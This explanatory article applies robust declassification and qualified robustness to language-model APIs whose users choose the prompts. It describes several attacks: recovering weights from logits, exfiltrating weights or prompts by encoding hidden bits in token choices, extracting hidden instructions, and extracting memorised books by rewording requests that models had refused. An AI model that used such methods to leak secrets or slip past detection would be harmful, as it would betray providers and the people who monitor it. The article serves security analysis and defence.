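# Robust declassification for language-model APIs whose users choose the prompts

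## Secrets, attackers and deliberate release in a model API

Robust declassification is a computer security condition for systems that must release some of their secret information. It requires that attackers cannot influence what is released or whether anything is released. Computer scientists developed it in the early 2000s for programs that mix trusted and untrusted parts. It is relevant to large language models because companies sell access to them through a model API (application programming interface), a service that takes a prompt and some settings from a user, runs the model and returns its output. The company often keeps secret the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Every output depends on the weights, and the user chooses the prompt, so a model API seems to give strangers the influence that robust declassification forbids.

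### How a prompt becomes an answer

A request to a model API consists of a prompt and settings. The settings in Google Cloud's reference documentation include a temperature, a maximum output length, a random seed and a switch for returning log-probabilities. The server splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs the model on them. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

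What follows is a loop of two steps, which Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, set out in detail. First the server turns the logits z into probabilities for the next token:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The server then draws a token. In one common method, it lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, derives a pseudorandom number from the seed and the position in the text, and picks the token whose interval contains that number. If three candidates have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the number is 0.7, the server picks the second candidate, whose interval runs from 0.6 to 0.9. The server adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer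 ends or reaches the length limit. The user receives the text and, on some services, the logarithms of some tokens' probabilities (log-probabilities).

This procedure should give the same text every time if the weights, prompt, settings and seed are the same. We can therefore write the API as a function of the weights θ, prompt p, settings s and seed r: output = F(θ, p, s, r). Real servers depart from this slightly. Rinberg and colleagues note that hardware and software effects often make two runs differ even with the same seed.

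### Labels, and the condition that no useful API meets

Information-flow research studies where data comes from and where it may end up. Its basic tool is a pair of labels on each piece of data. The confidentiality label marks who may learn the data, and the integrity label marks who may have influenced it. In the simplest scheme, data is either secret or public, and either trusted or untrusted. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, arrange the four combinations in a lattice, an ordering from the least restricted data to the most restricted. Public, trusted data is at the bottom and may go anywhere. Secret, untrusted data is at the top. The other two combinations lie between, and neither ranks above the other. Data may move up freely, from public to secret or from trusted to untrusted, but moving it down requires an explicit exception.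 A value computed from several inputs takes the most restrictive confidentiality label and the most restrictive integrity label among them.

When the possible attacker is an outside user, the weights are secret. They are also trusted, if we ignore that strangers wrote much of the training text. The user's prompt is untrusted, and it is public because the user already knows it. The answer depends on both the weights and the prompt, so the rule for combining labels makes it secret and untrusted, the top of the lattice, yet the API sends it to the user.

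The classical condition on such flows is noninterference: secret data has no effect at all on what the public can see. The version in the 2006 paper by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, compares two runs of one program. Take any two starting states that agree on everything public and differ only in their secrets. If an observer of the public data can never tell the two runs apart, the program satisfies noninterference. For a model API with the weights as the secret, the condition becomes

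F(θ₁, p, s, r) = F(θ₂, p, s, r) for all weights θ₁ and θ₂ and all p, s and r.

A model API that satisfied noninterference would be useless, because it would return the same text if random numbers replaced its trained weights. Every useful answer from a model API therefore violates noninterference.

Ordinary software has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In their survey *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a password checker, which leaks a little information even when it rejects a login, because the attacker learns that the password is not the one they tried. Another of their examples is a program that publishes the average of a set of secret salaries. Both programs violate noninterference while doing what their designers wanted.

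### Who controls the release

Declassification is the deliberate release of secret information. In programming languages that support it, the programmer marks each release with an explicit operation, so every other flow from secret to public still counts as an error. Endorsement is the matching exception for integrity, an explicit decision to treat untrusted input as trusted for a stated purpose.

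Marking the point of release does not make it safe. Myers and colleagues show why with a program of one line:

`if x then y := declassify(z)`

The variable z holds a secret, and the public can read y. The operation `declassify` changes the label of z but not its value. If x is true, the program publishes z; otherwise it does nothing.

An attacker who controls x can decide *whether* a release happens. For example, if x was meant to record that a customer has paid, the attacker can set it to true and get the secret without paying. An attacker who controls z but not x can decide *what* the program releases. Even without being able to read z, the attacker can cause another secret, such as a private key, to be copied into it, and the program then publishes the key through a declassification that the designer intended for other data. If the attacker can affect neither variable, they cannot influence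 the release, and the declassification is robust.

Informally, robustness means that an active attacker, who interferes with the system and watches it, learns no more than a passive one who only watches. (The formal definition compares pairs of attacks.) A designer who has established robustness can examine what the system releases when nobody attacks it, and need not think through every possible attack. Robustness does not show that the release was a good idea, since a program that unconditionally publishes its whole secret to everyone is also robust.

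Askarov and Myers give an example that is closer to a public service. A server holds old data and new data, and it may release the new data only after an embargo has passed, so it compares the time of the request with the embargo time. If the requester supplies the request time, they can claim a later hour and collect the new data early. The policy in the server's code is sensible, but the requester controls the value it depends on. Similarly, the user of a model API supplies the prompt, and nearly everything in the answer depends on it.

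The idea grew out of distributed computing. In secure program partitioning, a compiler splits one program across several machines. An adversary may control some of them and might use them to exploit a declassification that runs elsewhere. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) first stated the condition, for an abstract system of states and transitions. *Enforcing Robust Declassification* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2004) followed as a conference paper. The 2006 journal version states the condition for a small programming language and proves that a compile-time check can enforce it. It also introduces a weaker form for programs in which untrusted users legitimately make choices, such as which piece of information to buy, evidently because the strict condition would fail for many reasonable systems.

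Sabelfeld and Sands sort conditions on release by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. They place robust declassification under "who". Their best argument for including that heading is the example of a shop whose policy allows it to release at most four digits of a card number per purchase, for its logs, but doesn't restrict who picks the digits. An attacker can ask for different digits at each purchase and assemble the whole number, even though every release complies with the policy. A model API is open to the same kind of accumulation, since each answer reveals something about the weights and the user chooses the next question based on the last answer. The other headings matter here too, because a system that cannot satisfy a "who" condition might still satisfy a "what" condition, which for Sabelfeld and Sands includes limits on the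 *amount* released.

### Naming the secret and the attacker

Robustness is always relative to an attacker and a secret. Myers and colleagues describe the attacker by a point in the lattice, which determines what the attacker can read and change. The secret matters because the same program may protect one secret but not another. Anyone who writes a release condition for a model API must first specify both the attacker and the secret.

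Research papers seldom do this in a way that makes their results comparable. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as services. They point out that work on model stealing assumes a malicious user and treats the provider as the victim, while work on cryptographic protection assumes a prying provider. A guarantee developed for one of these settings may give no protection in the other.

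Two kinds of attacker account for most of the threats that come from choosing prompts or running the server. The prompting attacker is an outside user who can choose any prompts and read the answers, but controls no software on the server. The server attacker controls the software that runs the model and can alter what it returns. The secrets at risk are the model's weights, its training data and its context data. Context data is the text given to the model for a particular request, such as a developer's hidden instructions or documents fetched from a private store.

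| Secret | Prompting attacker | Server attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Works out parameters from the answers to chosen prompts | Hides pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers |
| Training data | Gets the model to recite text that it memorised | Runs the model without its filters and smuggles out what it recites |
| Context data | Gets the model to repeat hidden instructions or documents | Reads the context directly and smuggles it out |

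The standard example of stealing weights through prompts is the attack by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model's last step multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix to produce the logits. Typically, h is in the thousands and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so all the logit vectors lie in a space of only h dimensions. Somebody who collects more than h of these vectors can work out h and then recover the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. The researchers did this to two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, using returned log-probabilities and a setting that shifts the scores of chosen tokens. They obtained one layer, a small part of the model. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major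 models no longer offer the queries the attack relied on. These changes block this attack but don't show that other attacks would fail.

A server attacker already has the weights, so they don't need such algebra, but they must get the weights out unnoticed. At many points in an answer, several next tokens are plausible, and the attacker can use the choice among them to encode bits of a hidden message while the answer still reads as ordinary prose. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) notes that the message can also carry private prompts or arbitrary data, which is why the entries in the right-hand column of the table are so similar. To check for hidden messages, the owner can run the same prompt on a trusted machine and compare the outputs. This comparison doesn't help against a prompting attacker, who receives the answer the model really gives. Rinberg and colleagues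 expressly exclude from their scheme a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

Training data leaks through ordinary prompts as well. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained near-verbatim text of copyrighted books from four commercial models, and two of the four complied with a plain request to continue a passage. Context data can leak too. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which simple text queries reliably extracted developers' hidden instructions, including from live products. Whether a piece of context is secret depends on who is asking. A contract that a user pastes into a prompt is secret from every other customer but not from that user.

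The three secrets also differ in how badly noninterference fails. An API can leave one customer's files out of another customer's context without losing anything, so it is reasonable to demand noninterference between prompt and answer for those files. Timing is a separate channel. Zhou and colleagues describe a late-2024 audit of 17 commercial providers, seven of which shared cached prompts across users, so response times could confirm a guess about another user's prompt. Removing any one book from the training data would also leave a model about as useful. The weights can't be left out, because every token the model produces depends on them.

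A condition that protects a model's weights may hold while its abilities leak, so a provider who cares about the abilities has to name them as the secret. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in order to train their own models on the answers. This kind of copying targets what the model can do and does not require recovering any parameters. How much ability it transfers is disputed. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that imitation mostly picks up style and rarely capability, and Anthropic published no measurement of how good the copies were.

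If the weights are secret and a stranger writes the prompts, no useful API satisfies noninterference. Every API satisfies a policy that lets it return anything, but that policy permits an answer that spells out the weights digit by digit. The question is whether a useful API can satisfy a condition that is weaker than noninterference but still rules something out.

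## Testing the original condition on a model API

Robust declassification forbids some releases and permits others, so it is the obvious condition to try on a useful API. Myers and colleagues published the formal definition in 2006. A program is robust if any two secrets that look alike to the attacker under one attack also look alike under every other attack, so that the choice of attack doesn't change what the program reveals.

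### The definition and its typing rule

Myers and colleagues model the attacker as someone who writes part of the program. The trusted code has one or more holes, written [•], and the attacker fills each hole with their own code. If c[•] is the trusted program and a is the attacker's code, c[a] is the program that runs.

The definition considers only fair attacks, which read and write only data that is both public and untrusted and contain no `declassify` operation. Without this limit, the attacker could copy the secret straight into a public variable, and every program would fail the definition regardless of what the program itself releases.

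In symbols, c[•] is robust if, for all starting states M₁ and M₂ and all fair attacks a and a′,

⟨M₁, c[a]⟩ ≅ ⟨M₂, c[a]⟩ implies ⟨M₁, c[a′]⟩ ≈ ⟨M₂, c[a′]⟩.

The pair ⟨M, c[a]⟩ stands for a run of c[a] from state M. The sign ≅ means that both runs finish and the attacker sees the same public values in both. The sign ≈ is looser, because it also holds whenever one of the runs never finishes. The left-hand side uses ≅ so that attacks by incompetent attackers don't count there. An attacker who fills the hole with an endless loop sees nothing afterwards, so they can't tell any secrets apart. If that attack counted on the left-hand side, a program that publishes a secret after the hole would fail the condition.

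It would be simpler to compare each attack with doing nothing, but a small program shows why that isn't enough:

`x := 1; [•]; while x > 0 do skip; if x = 0 then y := declassify(z)`

If the attacker leaves the hole empty, the program loops forever, so there is nothing to compare. An attacker who sets x to 0 learns the secret z, while one who sets x to −1 learns nothing. The program is therefore not robust, but only comparing two active attacks shows this.

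A compiler cannot try every attack, so Myers and colleagues also give a typing rule that the compiler can check from the program's text. The compiler gives each expression the combined label of its variables. It also labels each point in the program according to the data that determined whether execution would reach it. At each declassification both labels must be trusted, meaning that the attacker influenced neither the data nor the decision to release it. A further rule keeps holes out of any branch that depends on a secret, because the attacker could learn the secret by noticing whether their code ran. The paper proves that every program that satisfies these rules is robust.

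In this language, a model API is one line:

`answer := declassify(F(θ, p, s, r))`

The model API fails the typing rule because the expression contains the prompt p, which is untrusted. If a filter reads the prompt and decides whether to answer, that decision is untrusted too. But the rule is cautious and rejects some programs that satisfy the definition, so we have to test the API against the definition itself.

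### An API that answers one kind of question

Askarov and Myers use a small program that publishes whether an attacker's number is less than a secret number. It makes a convenient miniature of a model API. Let the secret h be a whole number from 1 to 1024, in the role of the weights. The user sends a number u, in the role of the prompt, and the API answers "yes" if u is less than h and "no" otherwise:

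`[•]; answer := u < h`

The attacker uses the hole to set u. Suppose the secret h is either 2 or 3. With u = 0, the API returns "yes" for both values, so the attacker can't tell them apart. With u = 2, it returns "no" if h is 2 and "yes" if h is 3. The definition requires secrets that are indistinguishable under one attack to be indistinguishable under the other, so the API is not robust.

Forbidding some values of u would not help much. If the user can still choose between two numbers u₁ < u₂ from 1 to 1023, u₁ gets "yes" for both of the secrets h = u₂ and h = u₂ + 1, but u₂ gets a different answer for each.

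A single answer reveals very little here, only one yes-or-no fact. The API fails because the user chooses *which* fact.

### The general result

The same test works on a model API of any size. With the settings and seed fixed, the answer is a function f(W, p) of the weights W and the prompt p. The limit on output length makes every run finish, so "looks alike" means that the answers are equal.

One gap remains, since the attacks in the 2006 definition are pieces of code and a prompt is data. Cecchetti (2025), in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage*, restates robustness with untrusted input values in place of attacker code. The two versions give equivalent guarantees in a language with if-statements, provided the guarantee covers all programs. To represent a choice between two pieces of attacker code, one can write both into the program and let an otherwise unused input select which one runs. Chong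 and Myers, in *Decentralized Robustness*, likewise state the condition for any system whose state an attacker can modify, whether by changing code or by changing data. Choosing a prompt therefore counts as an attack, and the condition becomes

f(W₁, p) = f(W₂, p) implies f(W₁, p′) = f(W₂, p′), for all weights W₁ and W₂ and all prompts p and p′.

In words, any two candidate weight settings that agree on one prompt must agree on all prompts.

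A prompt sorts the candidate weights into groups, one for each possible answer. The condition requires any two candidates in the same group for prompt p to be in the same group for prompt p′. This also holds with p and p′ exchanged, so every prompt must produce the same groups. Whatever the first prompt is, its answer reveals which group contains the real weights, and later answers reveal nothing more.

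An API can meet this requirement in two ways. It can put all candidates in one group, so it reveals nothing about the weights and satisfies noninterference. Or it can have several groups, as long as its first answer reveals everything the API will ever release about the weights.

A language model does neither. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table that is part of the weights. Let W₂ be a copy of W₁ in which only the table entry for the word "zebra" is changed, by a large amount. (Assume that the model scores its output tokens with a separate matrix.) If the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, the model never looks up the changed entry, and W₁ and W₂ give identical answers. If the prompt contains the word, the answers can differ. So W₁ and W₂ agree on many prompts and disagree on others, and the condition fails.

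The example doesn't depend on how much detail the API returns, since even complete log-probabilities would be identical for the prompts without zebras. If the server draws a fresh seed for each request instead of using a fixed one, the same argument applies to the probabilities of the possible answers. Considering only weights that a real training run might produce would not help either, because two successive versions of a model will typically agree on some easy questions and disagree on harder ones.

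One might still suspect a technicality. In the miniature API, u = 0 is a foolish question that tells the attacker nothing, and the 2006 definition lets foolish questions count against a program. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, discuss a program where this matters:

`if s then p := u1 else p := 1 - u2`

Here s is secret, p is public, and the untrusted values u1 and u2 start at zero. Anyone who only watches sees 0 if s is true and 1 if it is false, so they learn s. An attacker who sets u1 to 1 sees 1 in both cases and learns nothing. This program fails the 2006 comparison, even though no attack reveals more than watching does.

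Kanniwadi and Myers avoid the problem by returning to the informal idea. They call a program robust if, for every active attacker, some passive attacker can produce the same observable behaviour, including whatever the active attacker learns and passes on. The program with u1 and u2 meets this definition because the passive attacker already knows s and can work out the rest.

To apply this to a model API, suppose a passive attacker sees only the answer to a default prompt p₀. To imitate an active attacker who asks p, the passive attacker must be able to work out f(W, p) from f(W, p₀), so the default answer must determine the answers to all other prompts. This version is more lenient because uninformative prompts no longer make the API fail. A useful model still fails, because its answer to a default prompt that doesn't mention zebras doesn't determine what it would say about them. The new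 definition also depends only on what a program does, not on where the programmer wrote `declassify`, so relabelling the code cannot make the API pass.

### Influence and amount

Robustness measures the attacker's influence over a release, not the amount released. Four versions of the miniature API show how much the two can differ.

| What the API returns | What one request reveals about h | Robust? |
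|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Nothing | Yes |
| Whether h is even, whatever u is | One fact, the same for every user | Yes |
| Whether u < h | One fact, chosen by the user | No |
| h itself, then whether u < h | All of h | Yes |

The last row is a program from Askarov and Myers, `[•]; low := h; low' := u < h`, where `low` and `low'` are public variables. The user influences `low'`, but the first assignment has already revealed h, so they could do the comparison themselves. Since `low'` reveals nothing new, there is no release for the attacker to influence.

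A provider whose API fails the condition could therefore make it pass by attaching a complete copy of the model weights to every answer, which is absurd. Failing the condition also does not show that an API is dangerous, since the version that answers "u < h" reveals far less per request than the version that publishes h. The provider needs a separate limit on how much a user could collect over many requests.

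### Servers that never finish

The test above treated each request as a program that ends. A real server keeps handling requests, and the 2006 definition does not work for such a program. Its left-hand side is true only if both runs finish, so if no run ever finishes, the condition holds automatically, even for a server that continually reveals its secrets. Anyone judging a claim that a service is robust should check that the claim does not depend on runs that never finish.

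Askarov and Myers close it by following what the attacker knows during the run. *Attacker knowledge* is the set of starting secrets that are consistent with everything the attacker has seen so far. The set can only shrink, and an output that shrinks it is a release event. In the miniature API, suppose that h is 7:

- With u = 0 the answer is "yes" and all 1024 candidates remain.
- With u = 5 the answer is again "yes", but only the 1019 candidates from 6 upwards remain.
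- With u = 10 the answer is "no", and only the 10 candidates from 1 to 10 remain.

The same word can carry different amounts of information depending on the question, so the new definitions track knowledge as well as outputs.

*Attacker control* is the set of attacks that would have produced the same releases so far. Despite the name, a larger set means the attacker has less influence. If every attack leads to the same releases, the attacker's choice makes no difference. *Release control* is the set of attacks that match the run so far and then go on to cause a release or end the program. In the strictest version, it also includes attacks that reveal something by making the program hang. A program is robust if every attack in release control just before a release is still in attacker control just after it. In other words, all attacks that could lead to a release at that point must lead to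 the same one.

With h = 7 and u = 5 again, release control before the answer contains every value of u, because every number gets an answer. After the answer "yes", attacker control contains only the numbers below 7. The value u = 10 is in the first set but not the second, so the API is not robust. This is the same result as before, but the test now works in the middle of a run that never ends.

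Attacker control is a fairly coarse measure. It groups u = 0 with u = 5 because both get "yes", although they leave different numbers of candidates. It detects the attacker's influence but doesn't measure how much the attacker gains from it.

The newer definition also takes into account the order of releases, which the 2006 definition does not. Suppose a server first answers whether u < h and then publishes h. Over a whole finished run, any two secrets look different whatever the attacker does, so the program satisfies the 2006 definition. It fails the newer one because the user's choice shaped the first release while h was still secret. The newer definition seems right for a service that runs for months, since a provider who plans to publish a model's weights next year still has a reason to care what users can extract today.

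An API that discloses something for some prompts and refuses others also fails the condition, because it lets the attacker decide whether information is released, as in the earlier program `if x then y := declassify(z)` with an attacker who controls x. But `[•]; while u > 0 do skip; low := h` is robust, even though an attacker can make it hang. Hanging only keeps the secret from the attacker, and Askarov and Myers treat it as an attack on availability, which their condition ignores.

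A program can also leak information by hanging. If it loops forever whenever u is greater than h, an attacker who can tell that it has stopped learns that h is at least u. One version of the framework counts such leaks and another ignores them. Ignoring them would be unwise for a public API. Cecchetti notes that these leaks can easily add up over several runs if a system restarts itself after hanging, and an operator would normally want a server to restart. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* gives a form of robustness that covers both unfinished runs and leaks through hanging, with theorems checked by computer.

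### What prompts get out of deployed models

The zebra argument shows that prompts affect what an API releases about its weights, and experiments show how large the effect can be for training data. In the book-extraction study mentioned earlier, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model a short opening passage, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue the text word for word. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book, until the model refused, signalled the end of the book or reached the request limit.

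They then compared the output with the real book and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. They tried thirteen books and, as a control, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models got past the opening stage with the control. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Type of opening request | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
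|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | Plain | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Altered | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Altered | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the plain request, and the researchers obtained the text only after changing the request's wording. This is very close to the failure that the definition describes, because the user's wording determined whether a release happened. Suppose the secret is whether the book was in the training data. A model that refuses the plain request may look the same either way, but the altered request brings out long passages that a model trained without the book could hardly produce.

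The choice of passage also affected what the models produced. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter of the Harry Potter book. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more of the text when they started again from the opening of each later chapter, but this also used more attempts and more of the original book, so the new starting points may not account for the whole gain. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing two ordinary settings that discourage repetition considerably altered the share of text recovered.

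These figures are at the high end, and most runs recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers chose mainly books that another model was known to have memorised. They used different settings for each model and warn against reading the results as a ranking. The results show that prompts can control a large release, but not how often ordinary prompts cause one.

Output that matches a book does not always count as a release, because the prompt may have supplied the text. A model that repeats a sentence on request reveals nothing about its training. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious case. Earlier researchers had searched for short prompts that would make a model produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and had treated success as evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues reproduced the result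 with Llama 2 13B, then did the same with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model could not have memorised that remark, so the match came from the prompt search.

One way to test for memorisation is to run the same procedure on training text and on comparable text that the model cannot have seen, and to claim memorisation only when the model gives the training text a clearly higher probability. In one test on Wikipedia, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token continuations of unseen text about 24% as often as continuations of text from its training data, so short matches are weak evidence of memorisation. This comparison resembles the one between two secrets in the definition of robustness, where an output reveals something only if a different secret would have produced a different output.

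The same work shows a weakness in conditions that demand exact equality. The probability that a model produces a passage depends on the prompt and is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. For books and Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage could be enough to show memorisation. Robustness, applied to the probabilities of answers, treats a difference that small like any other, although a user who sees only the text could not send enough requests to notice it.

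A dispute over another experiment shows how much the choice of test prompts matters. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models (trained them further on new examples) to expand plot summaries into full prose. They report that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not among the new examples. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that figure because it counts matches of only five words, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens (roughly 37 words), and because the summaries may have leaked phrases from the books. The objection looks sound, since in the experiments that trained on one author and tested on others, Liu and colleagues found 76.6% of the matched words in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% in runs of 50 or more. But the longest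 passages ran to more than 460 words, and Cooper accepts the long ones as genuine extraction.

Fine-tuning changes the model, which an attacker limited to prompting can't do, so the baseline result is more useful here. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o received the same kind of plot summaries for 81 books and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. An auditor who used only those prompts would have found almost nothing, although the model had memorised long passages from some of the books. If an API were robust, any one prompt would be enough to audit it, because every prompt would reveal the same thing. A model API isn't robust, so a clean result on one set of prompts is weak evidence of what an attacker's prompts will reveal.

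## Endorsing the prompt and saying what that permits

Myers and colleagues introduced their weaker form of robustness with an example that is close to a model API. A seller holds two pieces of secret information, y and y′, and lets an untrusted buyer choose between them:

`[•]; if x = 1 then z := declassify(y) else z := declassify(y')`

The buyer's code fills the hole and sets x. One choice releases y and the other releases y′, so the program isn't robust, because the buyer controls what it releases. But the seller doesn't mind which item the buyer picks, as long as the buyer pays. The provider of a model API is in the same position with a much larger catalogue, in which each prompt p selects the answer f(W, p).

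Such a seller needs to accept this one kind of influence while still treating every other kind as an error, and endorsement allows this.

### Qualified robustness

The operation `endorse(x)` returns the value of x unchanged and labels it as trusted. To define what a program with endorsements guarantees, Myers and colleagues pretend that `endorse` returns an arbitrary value, regardless of what the attacker supplied. A run from one starting state then has many possible outcomes, and two starting states look alike if the same outcomes are possible from both. The definition of robustness is otherwise unchanged, and the resulting property is called qualified robustness.

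If the seller's program endorses x before testing it, then under the fiction the program may release y or y′ whatever the buyer entered. Changing the attack doesn't change the possible outcomes, so the program has qualified robustness.

Battleship works the same way. Each player hides ships on a grid, and the opponent names a square to learn whether it holds a ship. The program endorses each move because every move is acceptable, then reveals the result for that square. If the opponent could use an unendorsed input to uncover a second square, the program would fail.

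A compiler can check the condition with one more typing rule. A program may endorse a value only at a point where the attacker cannot influence whether the program reaches it, and the attacker's own code may not endorse anything. Every program that obeys the rules has qualified robustness.

The converse is false, and some programs with qualified robustness are plainly insecure. Myers and colleagues give this one, in which the attacker controls y and z:

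`[•]; y := y mod 2; x := endorse(y);`
`if x > 42 then v := declassify(w);`
`if z then v := declassify(w)`

The last line lets the attacker decide whether to release w. In a real run x is 0 or 1, so the release on the second line never happens. However, the definition allows for x being 43, so it counts w as something the program may release anyway. The typing rules reject the program. A model API has the same weakness if the server strips something out of the prompt before endorsing it, because the definition still counts the answers to prompts that can no longer arrive as permitted releases.

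Askarov and Myers object that the fiction is somewhat ad hoc. It imitates what an attacker can do but does not describe how much control over secrets the attacker gains. They also raise a known problem: conditions about *possible* outcomes can stop holding when somebody turns a loose specification into a working program. Suppose a specification allows a server to return either bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the specification looks safe. But a server that always returns the secret bit meets the specification and leaks the secret. Sampling in a language model is open to this abuse because a server attacker can hide a message in the choice among plausible tokens.

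### Comparing only attacks that agree on the endorsed values

The 2011 replacement uses no arbitrary values. Each endorsement leaves a record of the value endorsed. When we judge a release, we set aside every attack whose endorsed values differ from those in the actual run. Askarov and Myers call these the irrelevant attacks. The remaining attacks must satisfy the earlier condition, which required all attacks that could lead to a release at that point to lead to the same one. The result is robustness with endorsements:

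(release control before the release) minus (irrelevant attacks) ⊆ (attacker control after the release).

A designer concedes different things depending on which value the program endorses. In the following programs, u is the attacker's number and h and k are secrets.

| Program after the hole | Accepted? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `low := endorse(u < h)` | Yes | The remaining attacks all get the same answer |
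| `low := endorse(u); low' := u < k` | Yes | The remaining attacks all use the same u |
| `low := endorse(u < h); low' := u < k` | No | The remaining attacks agree on the first answer but not on the second |

To see why the third program fails, let h be 7, k be 4 and u be 1. The first answer is "yes", so we exclude every u of 7 or more. Both u = 1 and u = 5 remain, but they give different answers about k. Endorsing one answer permits only that answer, whereas endorsing u would permit everything the program computes from u.

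The narrower concession looks safer, but for a model API it is worse. Suppose the developers forgot to remove a debugging switch d, which any user can set and which makes the server return the weights:

`[•]; output := endorse(if d = 1 then W else f(W, p))`

This program passes if the server endorses the output, because we then set aside the attacks that produce a different output, and the remaining attacks all produce the same one. Endorsing the output therefore means accepting any output, however it arose. If the server instead endorses the prompt p and leaves d unendorsed, the condition detects the fault, because two users who send the same prompt with different values of d get different releases.

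Where the endorsement occurs also matters. Askarov and Myers reject a program that endorses u only if u is positive but compares a stored number with the secret in either case, because the attacker decides whether the endorsement happens. So a server should endorse the prompt on every request, or at least on conditions that the user can't influence.

### What remains secret

The simplest API with an endorsed prompt is

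`[•]; x := endorse(prompt); output := declassify(f(W, x))`

It obeys the typing rules, since both inputs to f now count as trusted and the attacker cannot affect whether the last step runs. We can also check directly that the condition holds, because two attacks that agree on x get the same output from the same weights.

Real requests have many fields. Let e stand for the endorsed ones, n for every other influence on the server that an attacker might have, and r for random numbers that only trusted software controls. An API meets the condition if

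output = G(W, e, r)

for some function G. The important feature is that n does not appear. (The condition restricts releases only, so a server may send back a customer's own reference number in a separate part of the response. The number contains no information about the weights.)

This condition rules out the debugging switch and any effect of one customer's traffic on another customer's answer. The response format in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the company's current reference page for one of its APIs, includes a count of prompt tokens that came from a cache. If other customers' requests could fill that cache, the count would depend on something that nobody endorsed. Against a prompting attacker, the condition mostly requires that the API have no undocumented inputs. It is stricter against a server attacker, whose software may not alter the answer at all, though stating the condition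 does not enforce it.

The formula also shows how much the user may learn. Fix the seed and suppose that the user has sent prompts p₁ to pₙ. The candidate weights that are still consistent with the answers are

{W′ : f(W′, pᵢ) = f(W, pᵢ) for i = 1, …, n}.

The condition doesn't limit which prompts the user sends or how many. In the extreme case, the user learns the answer to every prompt, and the set shrinks to the weights that are *functionally equivalent* to the real ones, meaning they give the same answer as W to every prompt. The set can't shrink further, so the user may learn the model's entire input-output behaviour, but nothing that would distinguish the real weights from functionally equivalent ones.

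The order of the neurons in a layer is a good example of what stays hidden. Take a tiny network with one input a and two neurons:

f(a) = 3·max(0, a − 1) + 5·max(0, 2a + 4)

The server might store the numbers of the first neuron (1, −1 and 3) before or after those of the second (2, 4 and 5). Swapping the neurons swaps the two terms of the sum, which stays the same for every a, so no series of questions can reveal which neuron comes first. (This assumes exact arithmetic, since rounding can slightly reveal the order of addition.) A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096! possible orders, so about 43,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, of information about the weights remains secret however many prompts the user sends.

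That secret is worthless to a thief, because a copy works with its neurons in any order. The attack on OpenAI's ada and babbage models left a similar ambiguity, since it recovered a layer only up to a change of coordinates. This guarantee alone therefore does very little to protect the value of a provider's weights. The protection would have to come from the number of prompts needed to learn the behaviour, which the condition does not address.

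It also places no restriction on f. If the code around the model responds to one particular prompt by sending the weights file, that response is part of f and the API still passes, even though the user then learns everything about the weights, including the order of the neurons. A release condition for a model API must therefore specify f, for example as the ordinary loop of computing scores and drawing tokens.

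### What each field concedes

OpenAI's reference, which uses gpt-6.2-astra as its example model, lists several dozen parameters and warns that support for them differs between models. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes a newer interface that also lets the model search the web and files and call the customer's own code. The table shows what a provider permits by endorsing the main fields.

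| Field | What it does | What endorsing it concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Gives the model text, images or audio | The answer to any question |
| Temperature (0 to 2) | Sharpens or flattens the probabilities | The top-scoring token at 0, and more of the unlikely tokens at high values |
| Seed (deprecated) | Tries to make the sampling repeatable | The choice of random draw |
| Token biases (−100 to 100) | Add to the scores of chosen tokens | Comparisons between scores, even if the server returns only text |
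| Requested probabilities (up to 20 tokens per position) | Return log-probabilities | The numbers behind the choice of token |
| Model | Selects which model answers | The choice of which weights to question |
| Files | Add stored text to the context | For the weights, no more than the prompt does; for the files, the choice of what to release |
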